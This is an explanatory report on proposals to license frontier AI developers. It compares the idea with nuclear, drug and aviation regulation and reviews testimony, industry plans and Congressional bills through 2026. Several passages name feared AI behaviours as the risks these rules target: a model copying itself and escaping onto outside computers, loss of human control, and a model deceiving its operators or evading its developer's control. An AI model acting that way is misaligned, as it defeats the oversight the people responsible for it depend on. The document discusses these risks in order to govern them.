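# Licensing frontier AI developers on the model of nuclear, drug and aviation regulators

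## What is a licence, and what in AI development could require one?

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be illegal without it. The proposal to license frontier AI developers would require companies to get a licence from a government agency before they train, use or release frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. Only a few companies can afford to build them.

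Supporters of licensing usually point to three American agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the construction and operation of commercial reactors, and the possession of nuclear material. A utility needs its permission before building a plant and remains under its control for as long as the plant runs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines for sale after laboratory studies and several phases of trials in patients, and it also oversees the trials. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates, which are findings that an aircraft design meets its safety standards. A manufacturer earns one by testing prototypes on the ground and in the air before it sells the aircraft.

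### Permission and its alternatives

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) defines licensing as authority to do what the law otherwise prohibits, and adds that officials normally carry out a substantial review before they decide. Suppose an invented company, Tamarisk, is preparing its next model. Under a licensing law, Tamarisk commits an offence if it goes ahead without permission, however safe the model turns out to be. It bears the burden of proof, and it must wait until the agency approves, even if the agency is merely slow. The agency can also attach conditions to its permission or withdraw it later.

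In approval regulation, the regulator decides whether to permit a product based on test evidence that the applicant must produce. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes this for frontier AI, following the model used for drugs and aircraft. For other licences, the regulator assesses the applicant instead. A bar examiner, for example, checks a lawyer's training and character but does not review the cases the lawyer will later argue.

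Other kinds of rule require less of Tamarisk than a licence does. Under a disclosure rule, it publishes facts about its model or its safety procedures, and readers have to find any faults. Under registration, it files such facts with the government. New York's RAISE Act, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), requires large developers to file a statement with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. Tamarisk would have to show that it had filed, but not that its model was safe. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the company against a standard. Tamarisk must open its records, but the examiner has to find any problems, and a bad finding does not by itself stop a release.

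Liability applies even later. Tamarisk needs no one's permission, but it must pay damages if an injured person proves in court that the company was at fault. A recall power lets the agency order a product off the market if it can make the case for doing so. The FAA did something similar in early 2024, when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until inspectors had examined the aircraft.

The power to recall a product and the power to approve it differ in what happens when officials do nothing, as an understaffed agency often will. Tamarisk can keep selling until a regulator orders a recall, but if it needs a licence, it must wait until the regulator grants one. Salvador therefore goes too far in arguing that a regulator with the power of recall is effectively an approval regulator. Statutes can also mix the two powers. The American drug law of 1938 let a company sell a new medicine if the FDA did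 not reject it within 60 days.

A rule's name is a poor guide to what kind of rule it is. The useful test for a licence is whether an official may refuse permission on the merits. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, counts registration or any other "form of permission" as a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing their costs and benefits in detail, so it is in substance a licensor. Guha and colleagues note that even a disclosure duty can work as a licence or a ban if complying costs enough.

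### How a frontier model is made

Tamarisk starts with research. Its staff test methods on small models, sometimes in hundreds of experiments, and collect and clean the data that the large model will learn from.

The next stage is the large training run, or pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not yet suited to any particular use.

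Further training, or post-training, makes the model usable. Tamarisk gives the model worked examples, reinforces the answers that people prefer, and sets it mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. It alternates this training with testing until the results meet its specification. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds, post-training was generally thought to take about 1 percent of the computing (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). By mid-2025, observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training and from giving a model more computing time when it answers.

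At some point Tamarisk's own staff begin to work with the model. This is internal use: the model does real tasks, but only inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the public ones and wider powers, such as the ability to launch training runs. They cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI writes about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Developers increasingly use their best models to automate AI research itself, with little outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

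Release comes last, when Tamarisk lets customers use the model over the internet or download it. OpenAI reported six months of safety work and revision before it released GPT-4. Some models may never be released. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who answered clearly expected companies to keep models able to carry out AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but one participant gave a plausible commercial reason for keeping such models in-house. A company can keep its largest model to itself, so that rivals cannot copy its outputs, and sell cheaper models that have learned from it.

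These steps overlap in practice. Tamarisk's engineers may use an early version of a model while its post-training continues, and they may keep training the model after release.

### Where a licence could attach

A gate is a point in development that a company may not pass without permission. A law could set a gate at any of five points, which differ most in what Tamarisk could keep doing while it waited.

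| The licence attaches to | Without it, Tamarisk may not | While it waits, Tamarisk may still |
|---|---|---|
| The company | develop frontier models at all | work on models too small for the law to cover |
| The data centre | operate a large cluster of AI chips | experiment on smaller machines, or rent space in a licensed centre |
| The training run | start a run above a set size | do small experiments, and improve and use the models it has |
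| Internal use | put a new model to work in-house | test that model, and train others with the help of older ones |
| Release | offer the model to customers | use it in-house, including to build its successor |

A company licence resembles a bank's charter in that one application covers many products and the agency monitors the firm's conduct. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that government license both large models and the data centres that host them. Salvador's scheme requires approval for the training run and again for release. Before the run, Tamarisk would submit a description of the model, a timetable and a forecast of its capabilities, and the agency would verify the agreed security measures. During the run, Tamarisk and the agency would agree on what the finished model must demonstrate, and Tamarisk would do the tests afterwards. The case for requiring approval before training rests largely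 on the risk of theft, because a trained model is in effect a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid to train it.

Requiring a licence at release looks like the most familiar option, because drugs and aircraft need approval at that stage, but it is hard to decide what to test. Regulators can design a crash test because they know what cars do on roads. Guha and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single use and that its developer keeps updating it, so the agency must also decide which updates need a new application.

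Internal use is the hardest activity to license, since it may have no definite start. Tamarisk's engineers try a half-finished model on a few programming jobs in March, and by May most of the company's code passes through it. It is hard to say on which day they needed permission. California's and New York's laws already impose some duties on developers that use a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word.

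### Which models, or which companies

Nobody wants to license every AI model, so a law needs a threshold. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, which comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Policy papers often explain the unit, the FLOP, as operations per second, but the threshold is a total number of operations. Suppose that Tamarisk has 100,000 chips and that each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the training run reaches 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

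Existing laws use other thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that the European Union applies its heaviest duties to models trained with at least 10^25 operations and can also designate smaller models. California and New York reserve their main duties for developers that also have at least $500 million in annual revenue.

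Compute is convenient for a licensing agency because Tamarisk can estimate it before a training run begins, while capabilities are much harder to forecast. A law that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would also give Tamarisk a reason not to look for those capabilities.

Compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability, though. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that used reinforcement learning and longer "thinking", beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted only three models above that threshold: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, although its skill at finding software flaws had just led the White House to consider government review before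 release. Outsiders may have been unable to estimate its compute, but an agency that relied on outside estimates would still have missed the model that worried the government most.

The count of operations is open to dispute. If Tamarisk stops its run on day 28, it has used 9.7 × 10^25 operations, but the total might have to include the further training, the computing that generated artificial training data, or a stretch of the run that failed and had to start again. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions like these and expect companies to exploit the answers to stay just under the threshold.

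One proposal would cover companies based on how much they spend. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It compares these companies to banks, whose riskiness depends on how the whole firm behaves from day to day, unlike a pill, which does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The proposal leaves open whether covered companies should need a licence or face something milder. A high spending threshold spares small firms and should need fewer revisions, but it could miss a rival that spends less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly built its R1 model for about $6 million, though the experiments that led to it seem to have cost far more.

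A spending threshold establishes that Tamarisk is covered, but not which of its hundreds of training runs need permission. The law would probably have to go back to using compute to identify those runs.

### What a licence would slow

A binding condition makes a developer train a different model, train later or train less than it otherwise would. A paperwork condition is one the developer can meet by documenting what it would have done anyway. Suppose the agency requires a written plan for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Tamarisk already does such tests, so it only has to write them up. But if the agency requires defences against theft by a foreign intelligence service before the large run may start, and Tamarisk needs nine months to build them, the run starts nine months late.

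The same condition can be mere paperwork for Tamarisk but force a rival with weaker security to change what it does. Its effect can also change over time. The testing plan would start to constrain Tamarisk in the year it wanted to drop the tests. Conditions that only add paperwork seem more likely to become law. CSIS finds that the state proposals that passed were modest ones that mirror industry practice, while the heaviest failed. Those were not licensing laws, but legislators writing licence conditions would hear from the same companies.

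A licence condition that delays a model's release, even for a long time, may not slow AI progress. Suppose that Tamarisk finishes a model in June and the agency takes 90 days to approve it for sale. Customers get it in September, but staff have used it since June to write code and run experiments, and the next large training run begins in July as planned. The wait for approval has not slowed growth in capability, meaning the best that Tamarisk's models can do, whether or not outsiders have access to them. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release for this reason. The analogy with aircraft fails here, because an airliner waiting for its certificate does not help to design the next one.

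Delaying the release would also slow development in some ways, because Tamarisk would lose three months of sales, which help pay for chips, and three months of learning from its users. But the chips that would have served those customers could be used for research instead. The net effect would vary by company and is hard to estimate from outside. A licence meant to slow the growth of capabilities has to delay the training run, access to chips, or the internal use of models that speeds up research.

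Slower release helps if the fear is that criminals will misuse a model they can buy. But a model can be stolen, or escape its developer's control, before it is released. Outsiders can see exactly when a model is released, but they know what a company's best unreleased model can do only if the company tells them. A law that merely lengthened the wait between training and release could therefore look to the public much like one that had slowed AI development.

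## Who has called for licensing AI developers, and what did each ask for?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known call for licensing on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

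### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to propose two or three rules. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards requiring each model to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto outside computers, before release. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

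Senator Lindsey Graham proposed that an agency be able to revoke AI developers' licenses. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that an agency should clearly be able to put a developer out of business.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold for requiring a licence was by the amount of computing used to train a model, with a limit that could move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to influence people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Taken literally, the first example would have covered models already on sale, since another witness had just cited research in which chatbots changed their users'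 views. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, and not for what existing models could do.

Altman said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He wanted to leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. He did not want to exempt them from every rule, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

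In his opening statement, Altman asked for licensing and testing of both "development and release", so he wanted more than a check before sale. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggests "licensing or registration requirements", and registration is a much weaker demand.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, proposed a review like the FDA's. A developer would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outside scientists would judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus cared most about scale. He thought a company could offer a model to a million or even ten million people without outside review, but not to a hundred million. Research could continue in the meantime. Under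 this plan Tamarisk, the invented company from the previous section, could train any model and use it internally before any outsider saw it.

Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. Under Graham's questioning, she agreed that some tools might need a licence. Senator Josh Hawley predicted that the industry would capture any agency, and preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade, but he also worried about capture, which could produce rules that keep out small companies and change little else. Altman mainly feared that regulation would slow American companies and let China move ahead.

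### Microsoft's blueprint and the first detailed proposal

According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman's message. In a May 2023 blueprint, the company proposed licensing both models and data centres. A data centre is easier to supervise than a computer file because inspectors can visit the building. Microsoft would have needed both kinds of licence because it developed AI and rented out computing.

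*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest proposal. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. They wanted governments to start with safety standards and reporting duties, and to require licences only for the riskiest work, and only if milder rules looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified.

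A deployment licence would work roughly like drug approval. To get and keep permission to release a model widely, the developer would have to show compliance with the standards. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted to license development, because a model could be stolen, used internally, or used to invent things that the company sells without ever releasing the model. They cited as precedents the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and the American rules for laboratories that hold dangerous germs.

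Their suggested conditions for a development licence were security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. A careful company would already do much of this, so apart from security the conditions look like paperwork. They also listed standards that might come later, including a more restrictive one under which developers would avoid large jumps in capability. Regulators could define a large jump as a multiple of the computing used for the biggest model "known to be safe". If the multiple were three and that model had used 10^26 operations, the next training run could use at most 3 × 10^26. Such a rule could directly limit the leading developer. The proposal did not settle on a multiple or on which agency should be in charge.

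### Critics on feasibility, power and fit

In June, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had already argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, so governments would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and ever smaller computers as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They also estimated that Falcon, a leading open-source language model, had cost less than $1 million to train. The hourly chip prices they quote imply between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, though bulk buyers usually pay less.

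They concluded that licensing would buy a few years at most. This is a good argument against using licences to restrict a particular capability permanently. It is weaker against licensing the frontier, because the largest training runs can remain expensive while older capabilities become cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that a high computing threshold might be more feasible. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that their scheme depended on the frontier staying expensive. If millions of people could afford to build such models, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen society's defences.

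Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that licensing would leave a few companies in control of AI. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all, and employers who screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person. This warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce the law. Both can be true only if licensing stops small firms that obey the law but not those that ignore it, which is possible.

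Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected mainly that the Anderljung proposal would concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a deliberate attempt to find faults in the proposal. Howard argued that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. The developer's staff, he argued, would keep full access and could use the model to build better ones. Everyone else who wanted power would then have reason to steal the model, bribe someone for it or get a job inside the company. He also warned that a board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful body in the world.

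Howard wanted the law to regulate how people use AI, arguing that a model does nothing until someone uses it. But a developer that puts its own unreleased model to work is using it. And if thieves will try to steal powerful models, as he expected, that is a reason to require good security before training begins. His argument about power is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licences could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that officials might abuse their authority or come to favour the industry. They suggested powers against abuse of market dominance, help with compliance costs for smaller firms, and waiting periods before regulators could work for companies they had regulated. None of these measures would give outsiders access to the full models. Altman told the Senate that few companies could afford to build frontier models in any case, and that a small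 number would be easier to watch. The evidence on incumbents bears on whether licensing would entrench those few.

Guha and colleagues, whose definition of licensing the previous section used, objected instead that proposals for AI regulation often do not fit the harm they are meant to prevent, or require things that are technically or legally impossible. A companion policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), warned that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict agencies that already have authority over AI. The brief favoured reports of harmful incidents and outside audits, which would inform the government without a large increase in its capacity. It also said regulators were unlikely to apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" consistently without clear guidance. Altman's improvised examples for Ossoff support that view, and Anderljung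 and colleagues admitted that they had no fully satisfactory definition either.

The Brookings article argued that licensing would not be enough to oversee large language models, especially if it covered only the most capable ones.

### The retreat of 2025

Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. When its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a European-style system of prior government approval would be to America's position in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

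He could claim some consistency, since in 2023 he had reserved licensing for more powerful future systems and had warned about losing ground to China. But he had also proposed tests that a model must pass before release, with an agency to enforce them, which is prior approval. Commercial interest is one obvious explanation for the change. Politics is another, since Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the new administration's approach to AI as laissez-faire.

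Anthropic backed only transparency laws in this period. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained why in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A stricter law written then might have imposed useless work and missed the main risks. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that when the list of requirements was fixed, those that mattered very little could easily take up 95 percent of the effort. Transparency laws would produce evidence for stricter rules later.

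### Amodei's aviation model

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that it was time for steps previously left for "later". He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed the White House. His five-part plan would treat frontier models like aircraft, with technical tests and government power to keep unsafe models off the market.

1. A qualified third party must test every model above a threshold of training compute. It looks for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
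2. The government may "block or deter" deployment if the tests show an unacceptable risk. It may act only on those four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
3. The tester may be a government agency, as with the FAA, or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Supporters often call these private evaluators independent verification organizations.
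4. Developers must protect their models from theft, regularly hire people to attack their defences, and work with the government against major threats.
5. Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The second element could be a licence or only a veto, because it does not specify whether a developer must wait for the agency to decide. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the plan as an agency that could block a release from its first day, which fits either one.

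The remedy also does not fit the fourth risk, that a model could greatly speed up AI research. If a tester found that a model did this, the government could keep it from customers, but the developer could go on using it to speed up its own AI research. The essay does not propose a check before internal use. Amodei addressed that problem only in November, when he suggested a waiting period.

Amodei added that the aviation model might not last, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and would then need more aggressive rules. The essay does not say what those rules would be. It gives severe biological risk as an example of such a danger, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders there. Amodei did not want to legislate for that stage yet, for the same reason he had not asked for binding tests in 2024.

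### Hassabis's industry-funded body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity risks, and check whether users could get round a model's safeguards. Axios reported that Hassabis hoped to have it working by the end of the year. According to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, the plan covered both American and foreign models, whether open or closed.

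A voluntary scheme is not licensing, because a company that stays out breaks no law. By contrast, a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can expel it. An AI body could become a licensor in the same way if Congress later made membership compulsory, with the industry still paying for the examiners.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and Altman called it thoughtful, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same template, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The scheme the companies endorsed would begin without any power to stop a release, so their support does not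 show that they had come to favor licensing.

| Proposer | Date | Model regulator | Gate | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | May 2023 | Nuclear regulator (Graham's comparison, which Altman accepted) | Development and release | Developers, with independent auditors |
| Gary Marcus | May 2023 | FDA | Release to very large numbers of people | Developers make the safety case; outside scientists review it |
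| Microsoft | May 2023 | No single model | Highly capable models, and the data centres that run them | Developers and outside experts |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Several, including aviation, drugs and banking | Wide release, and possibly development | Developers, with outside experts |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | FAA | Release | A government agency or authorised private evaluators |
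| Demis Hassabis | July 2026 | FINRA | None at first; voluntary sharing up to 30 days before release | The industry-funded body |

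## What have the bills in Congress proposed, from the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to December 2026?

Congress has not passed a law that licenses AI developers, but its members have proposed measures ranging from a licensing agency to compulsory tests with no pass mark. The proposals differ most in what would happen after a bad test result. Suppose Tamarisk, the invented company from the earlier sections, has trained a model that gives beginners real help with making a biological weapon, and wants to release it anyway.

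### A licence in outline, 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman's testimony in May 2023. That September they published a one-page outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Its first proposal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

Companies would have to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The second group has little to do with frontier AI, since a small firm that sold face-matching software to the police would need a licence even if its model were modest.

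A licensed company would have to file information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The licensing body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework would also let injured people sue, an approach Hawley had said at the hearing he preferred to an agency.

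The framework left most of the hard choices open. It set no threshold for "sophisticated", no deadline for a decision and no amount for a fine. It did not say when Tamarisk would need its licence. The requirement to test before deployment suggests that it would need one before release, but the duty to register applied to companies still developing a model. The framework also gave no grounds for refusing a licence. Tamarisk could maintain all four programmes, test its model, record the alarming result and ask for permission. A strict agency might refuse, a lenient one might approve because the paperwork was complete, and either could cite the framework.

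### Tests without a pass mark, 2025

Two years later, on 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a full bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it can take effect only through a new act of Congress. The bill's duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce, and they can begin when a company takes steps to start the training run.

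Tamarisk would have to take part in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up. On request, the company would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include the code, the training data, details of the model's design, and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The bill provides for classified testing but has no rules on how the department must guard these files.

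The department's testers would attack the model's safeguards the way skilled criminals would. They would also estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control over the model, the model deceiving its operators, an enemy using it as a weapon, and significant harm to competition and labour markets. Tamarisk would then receive a formal report on the risks.

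The procedure ends with that report. The bill forbids anyone to deploy a covered system without taking part in the programme and supplying the materials, and it fines offenders at least $1 million a day. But it sets no standard that a system must meet and gives the Secretary no power to refuse deployment. If the department's report found that Tamarisk's model helps people make biological weapons, Tamarisk could still lawfully release it. It might not have to wait for the report, because the bill does not make release conditional on finishing the tests. The Secretary could delay release somewhat by asking for more materials, since Tamarisk could not lawfully release the model until it supplied them. But this is only a power to gather information, so the bill does not create a licence.

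The bill also defines "deploy" narrowly, as giving access to the model outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it openly. Tamarisk could therefore use the model in-house from the start, as long as it took part in the programme.

The senators treated the tests as a way to learn what a permanent law should require. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on licensing, certification and AI hardware monitoring. If the department took the full 90 days allowed to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to gather evidence. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

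S. 2938 was more precise than the senators' 2023 framework and would have required less. It set a threshold and a fine, and it no longer covered facial recognition. It dropped the proposed independent licensing body and relied instead on the Energy Department, whose secretary the President can dismiss. Licensing became one of the subjects on which the department would advise Congress. The department was a natural choice for secret tests because its laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, later reused the testing programme in a much broader draft AI bill. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

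### Licensed evaluators and emergency orders, July 2026

The next serious attempt came from the House in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its most disputed feature was a three-year preemption of state laws, under which federal law would override state laws on the same subject (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

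Obernolte introduced their revised text as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as it stood in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorted developers into three tiers.

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if it has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. A developer is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue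 and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in this tier.

The July text counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with those of the original training run, which settles one of the counting disputes from the first section. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not add a dangerous model trained with less computing than the thresholds require. Because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

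A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering, but it only has to file names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials have nothing to assess. The bill requires real licences only for evaluators. Each very large developer must hire an independent verification organization that the Commerce Department has licensed after checking its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The department must revoke the licence if models that the organization verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the organization had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

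If Tamarisk were very large, an evaluator would assess it at least every six months. The evaluator would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models, and judge whether the expected benefits of its models outweighed the catastrophic risks, much as the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms. An unfavourable finding would not stop a release. Tamarisk would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator would then give an opinion on that reply, and both the findings and the opinion would go to the Commerce Department. The text sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking these procedures, but none for declining to follow the recommendations.

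If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order Tamarisk to suspend the release, development or internal use of the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now but the disaster may be some way off, so Tamarisk's model would probably qualify.

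The Secretary would normally give Tamarisk notice and a chance to fix the problem before serving a provisional order, which would take effect at once. Tamarisk would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, so Tamarisk could lose the model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding and renew the order. Tamarisk could go to court before the final order only if it had a constitutional objection. After the final order, the court would consider only whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

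This strong power covers training and internal use, which S. 2938 did not restrict, and would normally extend to later models trained on the suspended model's outputs. But it works like a recall rather than a licence, and the government must show adequate evidence for an order. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not ban a model under another law, or require approval in advance, on that ground.

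The July bill would also have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for outside evaluation, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of outside evaluation includes any rule that requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model, so it appears to rule out a state licence. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this one had no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set terms for their own purchases. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the press release *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

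### Anthropic's draft, October 2026

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms and reports that Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its policies "sensible". Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

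Some coverage focused on those figures, such as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, though, and Politico traced the wording to California's AI laws. Anthropic's list of dangers is somewhat shorter, since the House bill also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two proposals differ more in who decides and when.

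The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop Tamarisk's model and defend the order afterwards, but under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The department would need its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had reported. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Courts normally give an agency's technical findings some weight, but here the judge would have to decide afresh what a model can do with pathogens. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm Tamarisk, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

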